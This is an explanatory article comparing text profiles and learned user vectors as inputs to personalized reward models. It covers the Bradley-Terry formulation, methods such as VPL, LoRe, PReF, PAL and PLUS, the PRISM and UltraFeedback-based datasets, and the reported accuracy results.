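# Text profiles and learned user vectors in personalized reward models

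## How a reward model is told who the user is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers train it on human judgements so that the responses people prefer score higher. They then use the scores to shape the behaviour of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the LLM writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM towards higher scores. Developers can also leave the LLM unchanged, have it write several responses to one prompt, and show the user the highest-scoring one.

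An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user. A personalized reward model can score it differently for different users, because some want a long explanation where others want two lines, and people who disagree about religion will often disagree about which answer on religion is better. To do this, the model needs an input that distinguishes one user from another, called the user representation. This is usually either a text profile, which describes the person's preferences in ordinary language, or a learned user vector, which is a list of numbers derived from the person's past choices. The choice between them affects accuracy, especially for new users, and whether people can read and correct what the system has stored about them.

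### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: a person reads a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and picks one. Most reward models link scores to choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x,a) is the score of response a to prompt x, the probability that the person picks a over b is

p = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

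The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the response the person chose has the higher score, where guessing yields 50%.

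Suppose two users compare the same pair of responses. Ana picks the detailed response a, Ben picks the concise response b, and the model has no information about which of them is choosing. If d is the score gap r(x,a) − r(x,b), the two records together contribute −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) to the training loss. The slope of that expression is 2σ(d) − 1, which is zero only when σ(d) = 1/2, so the loss is lowest, at about 1.39, when the two scores are equal. If the model gave Ana's favourite a two-point lead, the loss would rise to about 2.25, because the loss on Ben's record would rise by more than the loss on Ana's record would fall. A shared model therefore does best by predicting 50% for both users. Its pairwise accuracy on the two records is also 50% whichever response it scores higher, since any ranking gets one person right and the other wrong. A bigger network would not help, because the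 two contradictory records have identical inputs.

If the groups are unequal and 70% of users choose a, training settles on σ(d) = 0.7. The model then ranks a first for everyone, which is wrong for the other 30% every time. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) observed this in a simulated household. Most users wanted a robot to put a bowl on the desk, and the shared reward model learned to prefer the desk for all of them.

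The remedy is to add the user representation, written z, to the model's input:

p = σ(r(x,a|z) − r(x,b|z)).

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2025) uses this form, as does most work on the subject, though the notation varies. Ana's record and Ben's record now have different inputs, so the model can score one response two points above the other under Ana's z and two points below it under Ben's, and predict each actual choice with 88% probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so z can improve it only by changing that difference. A user's tendency to rate everything generously adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

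### What can stand in for z

The simplest method is to store a vector for each user, called an ID vector. It starts as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model until that user's recorded choices become probable. A user who was not in the training data has no ID vector. Nam and colleagues add that many datasets contain no user identifiers, partly for privacy reasons. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes a design that gives every user without an identifier the same generic vector, so the model can still handle these users but cannot tell them apart by that vector. The design also accepts written information about the user as a second input, which is left empty when there is none.

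An inferred embedding is also a vector, but it doesn't have to be stored, because a trained network called the encoder computes it from the user's past comparisons. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, an LLM converts each comparison into numbers, a smaller network merges these into a single vector, and the reward model uses that vector when it scores new responses. In their language experiments, the encoder used one to eight comparisons. The encoder can also compute a vector for a new user from that user's comparisons.

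The literature uses "user embedding" both for vectors stored under a user's ID and for vectors that a network infers from the user's comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) classifies existing methods, listing a "latent user embedding" for VPL and "few-shot group embeddings" for Group Preference Optimization. In both methods, a network uses comparisons that the user supplies at test time, so neither needs a stored entry. The paper also describes PAL, which represents a user by weights over a few shared preference prototypes. A report that embeddings fail for new users may therefore mean that the ID vector is missing, as it is for any new user, or that the encoder generalizes badly beyond the people it was trained on. More training users, or more varied ones, might fix the second problem.

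A text profile can be stated or inferred. A stated profile comes from what users say about themselves in a survey or on a settings page, while an LLM writes an inferred profile after reading the user's past choices or conversations. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) allow for both in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A survey can elicit the profile directly, and where no survey exists, an LLM infers it from example ratings. PLUS, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the LLM that writes the inferred profiles. One profile in their paper describes a user who "prefers detailed, balanced responses avoiding definitive statements when there's uncertainty". SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, instead prompts an LLM to guess the reasons behind each choice and builds a persona from the guesses that help prediction. In either case, the reward model takes the text as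 input along with the prompt and the response.

A system can also skip the summary and put the user's past comparisons directly into the model's input. This keeps all the information in the comparisons, but it makes the input long, and the model has to infer which features of the old choices matter for the new one. Sorensen and colleagues also test demographic facts, such as age or political affiliation, as input. These facts describe the person but are only indirect evidence of what the person prefers.

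An ID vector, an inferred embedding, an inferred profile and a set of raw examples can all come from the same record of a user's choices, and they differ in how they compress it. A stated profile adds information from outside that record. An experiment that compares a stated profile with a learned vector therefore tests two sources of information as well as two formats. If the profile performs better, the reason may be that the user mentioned something their few choices had not revealed. A cleaner test of text against vectors gives the same choices to an LLM that writes a summary and to an encoder that computes a vector.

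### Three test situations

Most disagreements about which representation is best arise from differences in who is in the test set. The easiest case is a known user with new prompts, where the model is trained on the person's earlier choices and tested on later ones. Nam and colleagues run a test of this kind with 1,000 people, reasoning that a model that has learned someone's preferences from five conversations should be able to predict their choices in a sixth.

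Predicting the choices of a new user with only a few comparisons is harder. None of this person's data went into training the shared parts of the model, but the system may look at a handful of their choices before it predicts the rest. Ryan and colleagues build their whole benchmark around this case. They reserve half of the users for testing and sort each user's conversations by time. The system builds the user representation from the first 50%, checks it on the next 20%, and predicts the choices in the final 30%. The first two parts together often contain only 5 to 15 comparisons.

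A new user with no comparisons at all presents what engineers call the cold start. Everything that depends on past choices is then empty, and the representations behave very differently:

| User representation | Known user, new prompts | New user, a few comparisons | New user, no comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID vector | Look up the stored vector | Fit a new vector first | Generic vector |
| Inferred embedding | Run the encoder | Run the encoder | Default vector |
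| Inferred profile | LLM writes it from past choices | LLM writes it from past choices | None, unless earlier conversations exist |
| Stated profile | Use as given | Use as given | Use as given |
| Raw examples | Insert past comparisons | Insert past comparisons | Empty |

The exception for inferred profiles matters because chatbot users normally get one response rather than a choice between two, so they may have a long conversation history but no comparisons. Nam and colleagues show that an LLM can write a usable summary from such conversations, while VPL's encoder requires pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

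### The datasets

Of the datasets that recur in this research, PRISM and PersonalRewardBench record the choices of real people, while the UltraFeedback sets and Pets contain only simulated users.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through an online crowdwork platform in late 2023. In an initial survey, participants reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and described in their own words their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system. They then held up to six conversations with LLMs, some on any subject they liked and others on something controversial or close to their values. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset contains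 8,011 conversations, 21 models and 68,371 rated responses. Research groups that want pairwise comparisons must convert these ratings, and they use their own rules to do so.

PRISM is valuable here because it holds a stated profile and a record of behaviour for the same person. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for preferring a response, though they suspect that the choice of topics, models and questions explains some of the mismatch. The data also show that people share a good deal of taste but still often disagree. In the US sample, the best-liked model came first about 45% of the time in a field of four, compared with 25% if all four were equally liked. The sample is English-speaking and skews white, Western and educated. The models were also instructed to keep responses to 50 words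 or fewer, so PRISM is of little use for studying who likes long answers.

PersonalRewardBench, from Ryan and colleagues, takes 723 users from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The PRISM part has 16,705 comparisons, with a median of 22 per user; the Chatbot Arena part has 1,338, with a median of 7. The team kept only users with at least five comparisons, used an LLM to discard questions on which reasonable people would not differ, and dropped every pair on which five LLM judges all agreed. This filtering deliberately makes the benchmark hard, so accuracies on it are lower than they would be on everyday traffic. The Chatbot Arena part is also very small, with only 23 users available for training and about two choices to predict for a typical test user.

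The UltraFeedback sets are built from a public collection of about 64,000 response pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Poddar and colleagues used these scores to simulate users who each care about exactly one attribute. P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and includes only pairs on which they disagree, with about 4,000 pairs labelled by each. P-4 has four users, one per attribute, with about 7,500 pairs each. Like Ana and Ben, the two P-2 users always make opposite choices, so a shared model should score about 50%, and one built on the small language model GPT-2 scored 49.84%. Nam and colleagues use the same names for larger versions, with 10,000 training examples for P-2 and 40,000 for P-4, and their P-4 users may care about several attributes at once. Their shared model reaches about 58% on P-2, which would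 not be possible if the set were balanced and the users' choices exactly opposed. The two versions of P-2 must therefore differ in more than size, and accuracies on them are not comparable.

Pets is a toy dataset for which Poddar and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 sentences about each of four animals. They invented two groups of users who agree that birds are best and rabbits worst but disagree about dogs and cats, so only one of the six possible pairings is in dispute. The results suggest that a high average can hide a complete failure on the one pairing that divides users. A shared model scored 94.92% on the full set but 63.27% on the dog-and-cat pairs alone, where it beat 50% only because one group supplied more of the data.

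The simulated sets also make new users easier to model than the term "new user" suggests. A test user in P-2 provides new comparisons but belongs to one of two types already present in the training data. Because the two types disagree on every pair in the set, a single comparison is in principle enough to identify the user's type. Nam and colleagues therefore made a stricter version of Pets, in which the model is trained on users who choose between dogs and cats and tested on 200 comparisons from users who choose between birds and rabbits.

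## The case for learned user vectors

Supporters of learned vectors argue that people have trouble describing their own preferences. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) observe that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one response to another, and may not know some of their own criteria. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add that users would struggle to state how much weight each quality should get. A pairwise comparison avoids this difficulty because the person only has to choose. Someone who picks the response with shorter sentences nine times out of ten has revealed a taste for short sentences, even if they have never noticed it.

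Training also fits a vector directly to the task of predicting the user's choices. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each number in small steps in whichever direction makes the user's recorded choices more probable. With an inferred text profile, an LLM has to notice a pattern in the choices and describe it, and the reward model then has to interpret the description. Each step can lose information, and gradient descent cannot make a sentence slightly more accurate the way it can change a number from 0.31 to 0.32.

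Vectors also take little storage and computation. A vector of 32 numbers at ordinary precision takes up 128 bytes, so the vectors of a million users fit into 128 megabytes. In some designs, the large network processes a response once, and scoring it for another user takes only a few multiplications. A reward model that reads text profiles must process the response again for each new profile. The saving is largest when the system adapts to new people. Barreto and colleagues fitted a small set of numbers for each of 500 test users, and noted that retraining all two billion parameters of their reward model 500 times would have been infeasible.

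### A table of vectors, and an encoder that replaces it

The oldest design stores the ID vectors in a table with one row per training user, and developers label each comparison with the number of the user who made it. At each training step, the program looks up that user's row, computes the loss, and adjusts both the row and the shared network. The network is therefore trained on everyone's comparisons, while each row is trained only on its own user's. Barreto and colleagues think the labels require little extra work, because whoever collects the ratings already knows which ones came from the same person and can use a number instead of a name.

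For a user who arrives after training, the system must fit a new vector, and how well this works depends on how the network uses the vector. Barreto and colleagues tested a design by Park and colleagues that fits the users' vectors together with several non-linear layers on top of a frozen language model. With ten comparisons from each new user, the design reached 55% accuracy with three layers and 52% with five, while a shared model that ignored the user reached 63%. With a hundred comparisons per user, accuracy rose only to 57% with three layers and 56% with five. Barreto and colleagues attribute these results to the design having too many parameters for so little data.

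VPL, the method of Poddar and colleagues, handles a new user by running its encoder on the person's comparisons, without any fitting. During training, the program picks a user, draws a few of that user's comparisons as context, and holds out another to predict. A frozen LLM converts the text into numbers. The encoder then merges the two responses in each context comparison and combines the comparisons through a self-attention layer, which can give some more influence than others. It outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible user vectors, with a mean and a spread in each dimension. The program draws a vector z from this distribution, and a small network uses z to score the two responses in the held-out comparison.

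If C stands for the context comparisons and q(z|C) for the encoder's distribution, training maximizes

E[log p(choice | x, a, b, z)] − KL(q(z|C) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E averages over draws of z, and the expression inside it is the Bradley-Terry log-probability of the user's actual choice. The KL divergence is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution with no information about the user. If the prior is a standard bell curve, a dimension with mean μ and standard deviation s adds ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) to the penalty. This amount is zero at μ = 0 and s = 1, where the encoder's output matches the prior, and about 2.3 at μ = 2 and s = 0.5. Training therefore favours a distinctive and precise vector only where the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could place each training user at an isolated point, and the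 scoring network would not be trained on the space between those points. Bose and colleagues explain that the random draws push the network to give meaningful scores throughout that space, where a new user's vector may fall.

All users share the encoder and the scoring network, and only the set of comparisons and the vector computed from it are specific to each user. To get the encoder to work on larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues had to show it each training comparison four or eight times with different context comparisons from the same user. They also found that different values of z produced scores on very different scales, which disrupts any later training on those scores. To address this, they replace the raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the option to the others in the data.

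On Pets, VPL predicted every choice between dogs and cats. On P-2 it scored 74.75%, while the shared model was at chance, and on P-4 it scored 61.49%, against 53.48% for the shared model. Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama 2 raised the P-2 score to 76.41%. The test users all belong to types that were in the encoder's training data, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a person unlike anyone in that data.

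### Shared features with personal weights

Three teams arrived at almost the same alternative in 2025. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF, and Barreto and colleagues speak of reward features. In each design a shared network φ computes several scores for a response, and these scoring functions form the reward basis. User u has one weight for each score, and the personal reward is the weighted sum

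r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y).

The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which Bose and colleagues describe as reconstructing a large table of users' opinions about items from a small number of recorded choices. This is possible if a few underlying factors explain most of the table, because each user then needs only one weight per factor. A film service can store the factors for every film, but an LLM can produce practically unlimited responses, so LoRe trains a network to compute the factors from the prompt and the response.

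Suppose the basis has two features, which happen to track detail and directness. In the example of Ana and Ben, response a scores 1.0 higher than b on detail and 0.5 lower on directness. Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2), so for her a leads by 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7 points, and she prefers it with probability σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67. Ben's weights are (−0.4, 1.0), so for him the gap is −0.4 × 1.0 + 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.9, and he prefers a with probability σ(−0.9) ≈ 0.29. The network computes the features of the two responses once, and the predictions differ only because the weights do. In practice, the features have no names, because training finds whatever scoring functions best explain the choices.

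When a new user arrives, the system freezes φ and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Suppose Carla joins with weights (0, 0), so the model gives a and b equal chances, and she picks b. One gradient step of size 1 moves her weights by half the feature difference in b's favour, to (−0.5, 0.25). The predicted probability that she prefers a then falls from 50% to σ(−0.625), or about 35%. The step changes both weights, but we can't tell from her choice whether she objects to the detail or likes the directness. A comparison between two equally direct responses would help to separate these explanations. PReF applies this principle by choosing pairs whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights that remain plausible.

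Training the shared part is harder than fitting a new user, because the features and the weights are both unknown and the formula multiplies them together. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the solution is not unique, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. When they trained from random starting values, the results varied widely from run to run. PReF therefore begins with singular value decomposition, a matrix technique for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of users and their choices. It then refines the features and weights by gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights.

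This procedure needs many users to judge the same pairs, which is rare in existing data. PRISM participants each held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used LLMs to simulate users and supply 50 choices per prompt.

LoRe, unlike the other two, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Ana's weights meet this requirement, but Ben's don't. The personal score gap must then lie between the two feature gaps, here −0.5 and 1.0, so no user's probability of preferring a could be below σ(−0.5), or about 38%. LoRe could represent Ben if training added a feature that rewards brevity, but it could not give the detail feature a negative weight. Barreto and colleagues call this a slight loss of expressiveness.

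The weights can also steer the LLM that writes the responses. Bose and colleagues cite methods that train one language model for each function in the basis and combine them for any set of weights when a user asks a question, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate LLM for every person. Barreto and colleagues say this easy adaptation may be the main reason to choose a weighted sum over more complicated designs.

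### PAL's prototypes and its results

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a blend of K prototypes, which can be thought of as typical users. The user's weights w_uk are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe. In the variant PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point, the location of that typical user's favourite response in a learned space. Blending the prototypes p_1 to p_K gives the user's own ideal point a_u = Σ w_uk p_k, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point. Ben, for example, might have a weight of 0.8 on the prototype for a typical user who likes concise answers.

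PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt. Each prototype g_k maps the prompt to a direction in the learned space, and a function f maps the response into the same space. The score measures how well the response aligns with the user's weighted sum of these directions: r_u(x,y) = f(y) · Σ w_uk g_k(x). This equals Σ w_uk (f(y) · g_k(x)), a weighted sum of K scores, so PAL-B is a special case of a reward basis, as Bose and colleagues note.

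In both variants all users share the prototypes and the mapping f, and each user has only K weights. Chen and colleagues suggest starting a new user's weights at the average of the known users' weights, then fitting them as the user makes choices, with everything else frozen. They also prove, for a simplified linear version of PAL-A and a large enough training population, that the number of comparisons each user must supply grows roughly with K. Without prototypes it would grow with the dimension of the underlying representation, which is usually far larger. They acknowledge that PAL cannot represent a user whose taste is not a blend of the prototypes.

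Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of paired machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They used a version in which preferences depend on summary length, with a majority group preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. The baselines use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an LLM on comparisons without a separate reward model. The personalized DPO models come from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, whose design includes a generic vector for users without an identifier.

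| Model | Accuracy, known users | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, the same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized DPO, individual vectors | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalized DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, small network on a frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model trained as well | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The larger PAL model beats personalized DPO by 1.7 points on known users, with about 6.3 billion fewer parameters. Its 36-point lead on new users is less impressive than it looks. PAL received ten comparisons from each new user, whereas personalized DPO treated all new users alike, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of having any information about the person. The task is also simple, because the ten comparisons only need to show whether someone prefers long or short summaries. Shenfeld and colleagues later compared methods on simulated users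 with more varied tastes, and PAL performed much worse than both PReF and VPL.

Pick-a-Pic records which of two AI-generated images people preferred. The strongest baseline was PickScore, a shared reward model with 986 million parameters. PickScore's training data overlap with part of the newer test set, so Chen and colleagues compared the models on the 7,804 test pairs without overlap. PickScore scored 68.0%, while PAL scored 70.0% when trained on the same version of the data as PickScore and 70.5% when trained on the newer version. PAL trained only 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image model. On the older test set, PickScore was slightly ahead, at 71.9% to 71.1%.

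The gain on Pick-a-Pic is poor evidence for personalization, because PAL already beat the previous best result with K = 1. With a single prototype, every user has the same weight of 1 and gets the same scores. Chen and colleagues argue that strict instructions lead annotators to follow the instructions instead of their own taste, and that a few users supply a disproportionate share of the choices. They therefore built a version with artificial disagreement by adding colour filters to the images and simulating one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue. With the largest share of filtered images, PAL reached 95.2% and the shared model 75.4%. PAL can evidently exploit this kind of disagreement, but neither this test nor the results on summaries show how much of the disagreement between real people it captures.

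### Comparisons with prompted language models

Barreto and colleagues compared reward features with LLMs that read the user's raw examples. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels, its use of alliteration, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic user likes or dislikes each property, which makes 8,192 possible users, and prefers the response with the higher total score across them. The team trained on UltraFeedback prompts and responses with choices from 60 of these users and tested on 500 others. The model was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn useful features from the users' choices.

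With ten comparisons from each new user, the model with 32 learned features predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, compared with 62.6% for the shared model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten of the user's past choices in the prompt, performed at about chance. Fitting personal weights to features from the shared model gave an accuracy of only 62.9%. Personal weights therefore helped only when the features came from training that distinguished between users, apparently because training on everyone's choices as though they came from one person had not produced features along which people differ.

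The comparison favours the vectors because the users' preferences are weighted sums of fixed properties, exactly as a reward-feature model assumes, and because some of those properties, such as a response's share of vowels, matter to few real people. The team also suggests that the LLMs failed because they did not use the examples and instead judged responses by their own standard of quality, which has little to do with the 13 properties. A follow-up test supports this. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63.4% without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o scored 63.9% with ten. The LLMs could judge helpfulness moderately well, but seeing the user's choices did not improve Gemini's accuracy.

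The wording of the prompt may have caused part of this. Barreto and colleagues told the LLMs to judge quality impartially and as objectively as possible. They presented the past choices as examples to help the models understand the task, but did not say that one person had made them or that the goal was to predict that person's next choice. These instructions could have led the models to ignore the user's unusual preferences. The result shows that adding examples to a standard judging prompt can fail to help, but it leaves open how well LLMs would do with a prompt that asks for personalization, or with a written summary of the same choices.

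The reward features also needed more than five comparisons to beat the shared model. In the same experiment, accuracy was 55% after one comparison and 59% after five, below the shared model's 63%, then rose to 77% after thirty and 79% after ninety. A system that switched every new user to personal weights immediately would initially serve them worse than one with no personalization. It could instead use the shared score for the first few choices, or start from average weights as Chen and colleagues propose.

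To get closer to real tastes, without controlling the underlying properties, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as simulated users, because developers had trained these models on real people's choices. They removed the examples on which nearly all of the models agreed, trained on all the models but one, and predicted the left-out model's choices from 50 comparisons. The reward features matched or clearly beat the shared model in most cases. However, each simulated user averages over many people, so this setup probably understates how much individuals disagree.

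Shenfeld and colleagues come closer to testing the claim that choices reveal more than people can say. They gave an LLM the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an AI system, using them as a system prompt, the standing instructions that an LLM reads before a conversation. The resulting responses beat non-personalized ones in 61.9% of cases, while PReF's did so in 76.7% after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. But LLMs playing the participants made those comparisons, and an LLM judged the responses. PReF also used its reward model to guide the writing of each response, while the system-prompt method used the LLM's ordinary output. PReF's lead may therefore come partly from that guidance as well as from the user representation.

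The same team ran a study with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to fit that person's weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated users, so features learned that way can carry over to real people. The study didn't test personalization based on volunteers' descriptions of their preferences in words, so it supports vectors only over a system that doesn't personalize.

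### Whether a short vector discards too much

A fixed-length vector uses the same few numbers to represent a person whether they have eight recorded choices or eight thousand. The objection is that this compression must discard context, such as what the person was asking and what was special about the responses. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which compressing information inside an LLM into a single vector hurt the LLM's performance. They reply that VPL compresses the user's choices without this loss, and that the two types of user in P-2 form separate clusters in a plot of its vectors. However, distinguishing two types of user requires little of the vector's capacity.

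A handful of choices contains little information, so a short user vector need not lose much. Ten choices between two responses have 1,024 possible outcomes, and six decimal numbers can distinguish far more cases. Shenfeld and colleagues also found little improvement beyond six features on PRISM, using simulated choices and 40 comparisons per user. But the number of features needed depends on the population. Barreto and colleagues, whose synthetic users had 13 independent tastes, needed at least 32 learned features before accuracy held up well in populations with strong disagreement. Simulated users may also have simpler tastes than real ones, in which case six features would be too few for real users.

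Fixed weights can also represent tastes that vary with the prompt, because the features take the prompt into account. If the basis includes a feature for brevity on factual questions and another for detail on programming questions, one set of weights can describe a person who wants both. PAL-B models this directly by giving each user a different ideal for each prompt.

This defence works only for distinctions that the shared features capture. Barreto and colleagues want features that many users have in common, because too many features can produce what is in effect a separate reward model for every training user, losing the benefit of pooling their data. A beekeeper's choices can show that she wants gardening advice to take her hives into account, but if nobody in the training data had a similar concern, there will probably be no feature for it and so no weights that can express it.

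## The case for written profiles

A text profile could state in one sentence that the beekeeper keeps bees and wants gardening advice to take her hives into account. Nobody else in the training data would need to share that concern. The language model inside the reward model has already learned from its training text which pesticides kill bees, so it can connect the sentence with a response that recommends one. The central argument for text is that the system doesn't have to learn what a preference means from the person's choices, though it still has to find out what the person prefers.

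A written profile such as "prefers short, sourced answers" applies equally well to subjects on which the user has never made a choice, whereas the numbers in a learned vector have no meaning until training links them to recorded choices. In an example from Sorensen and colleagues, a trained model predicted how someone would judge the morality of deciding not to get a vaccine. The model gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% when the profile put the collective good above individual needs. Neither profile mentioned vaccines, so the model had to derive the judgement from a more general value.

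Written profiles are also practical because they fit into any prompt. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* that an ordinary LLM can receive information about a user only through its prompt, and that companies offer many models without access to the internals, where a vector would have to go. The system can write a profile once, store it, and reuse it for every later question.

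Almost any text about a person can be used to write a profile, including survey answers, old conversations and a note from the system's designer. Nam and colleagues tested this on their simulated UltraFeedback users by removing the rejected responses from each user's history, so that the LLM writing the profile saw only what the user had chosen. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 69.4% to 68.3% on P-2 and rising from 61.8% to 62.5% on P-4. However, this test was easier than working from ordinary chat logs, because the user had still picked each remaining response over another. In a chat log, the response is whatever the model happened to produce, and the evidence of the user's preferences is in their questions and follow-ups.

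An inferred profile doesn't require users to describe their own preferences, which supporters of vectors stress is difficult, because users only have to choose between responses. A more serious objection is that the LLM may describe the wrong preference. Someone may pick a response for its length, tone, facts or politics, and the LLM can write a fluent summary based on a feature that had nothing to do with the choice.

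### How PLUS trains the writer of the profile

PLUS, the method of Nam and colleagues, addresses this objection by judging a profile only on how well it predicts. It uses two language models. The summarizer (3 billion parameters) writes the profile, and the reward model (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) uses it to score responses.

Each round of training begins with a batch of comparisons, and each comparison comes with a few other choices by the same user: three in Pets and PRISM, two to four in the UltraFeedback sets. The summarizer reads these past choices and writes a profile of under 50 words, or under 100 for PRISM. The UltraFeedback prompt instructs it to reflect on what the user preferred about the chosen responses and not to focus on the topics of specific conversations. The program then places the profile before the new prompt, and the reward model scores the two responses. If z is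 the profile, the summarizer's reward is

R(z) = log σ(r(chosen|z) − r(rejected|z)),

which is the log-probability that the reward model assigned to the user's actual choice.

Ana, for example, prefers detailed responses. A vague profile such as "likes clear answers" might leave the two scores equal, for a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69. The profile "prefers detailed explanations" might give the detailed response a two-point lead, which would raise the reward to −0.13. A profile that wrongly called her impatient with detail might give the other response the two-point lead, and the reward would fall to −2.13. The summarizer learns only from which of its profiles led to better predictions, without example profiles written by people.

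Because gradient descent cannot adjust the words of a profile directly, PLUS trains the summarizer with a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The reward arrives only after the last word, so a third network, the critic, estimates at each word how well the profile is likely to do. PPO then makes the words in better-than-expected profiles more likely and the words in worse ones less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change these probabilities.

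After updating the summarizer, the program updates the reward model on the same comparisons and profiles, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Both models change slightly each round, so the summarizer learns to write profiles that the current reward model can use, and the reward model adapts to those profiles.

### Whether training removes irrelevant details

The Pets dataset provides examples of the failure critics describe. The only useful fact about a user in Pets is whether they prefer cats or dogs. An untrained summarizer wrote that one user preferred "short, factual information" and tended to reject detailed anecdotes, which describes the style of a few sentences but omits which animal the user prefers. For another user, it listed playfulness and loyalty, which fit both animals. After training, a typical profile described a user "interested in information about cat behavior and properties"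 and explicitly excluded dogs. The reward model can use such a profile to predict the user's choice even when a new sentence concerns a trait absent from their earlier choices.

These bad summaries were rare. Nam and colleagues took them from cases where the prediction was wrong, and the untrained summarizer already led to 96.2% accuracy on Pets, compared with 99.8% after training. The UltraFeedback sets test the point better, because users there differ in subtler ways. In the following ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time, all models except GPT-4o come from the Qwen family:

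| Profile written by | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (shared model) | Trained, 3B | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Trained summarizer, 3B | Untrained, 3B | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| Untrained summarizer, 3B | Trained, 3B | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | Trained, 3B | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarizer trained with the reward model, 3B | Trained, 3B | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| Designers, who state the user's true priorities | Trained, 3B | 69.0% | 73.1% |

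On P-2, GPT-4o's profiles improved on the shared model by only half a point, although GPT-4o is a far stronger writer than the small summarizer. Training the small summarizer together with the reward model added about ten points. GPT-4o had no information showing that the users in this set differ only in whether they care about helpfulness or honesty, and a sensible general summary of two to four choices will often mention something else. The trained summarizer learned from thousands of predictions which distinction mattered. The figures in the table come from single training runs, but the half-billion-parameter reward model gave almost the same result over three runs, with 69.4% for a trained summarizer and 59.9% for an untrained one.

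The results on P-4 are less favourable to PLUS. The trained summarizer beat GPT-4o by less than two points, and accuracy was still more than ten points lower than when the reward model was given a sentence stating the user's true priorities. That sentence is itself a text profile, so text can express these preferences and the reward model can apply them. The gap must arise because either the summarizer fails to work out the priorities from a handful of choices, or those choices don't contain enough information to identify them. On P-2, where there are only two types of user to tell apart, the trained profiles did as well as the true ones.

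The ablation also limits the claim that a language model already understands profiles. When the reward model was untrained, accuracy was near or below 50% in every configuration, even with trained profiles, presumably because the model had never learned to turn a judgement about a response into a score. So even if a language model understands what "prefers honesty" means, it still has to be trained to score responses given a profile, though this training can use everyone's data together.

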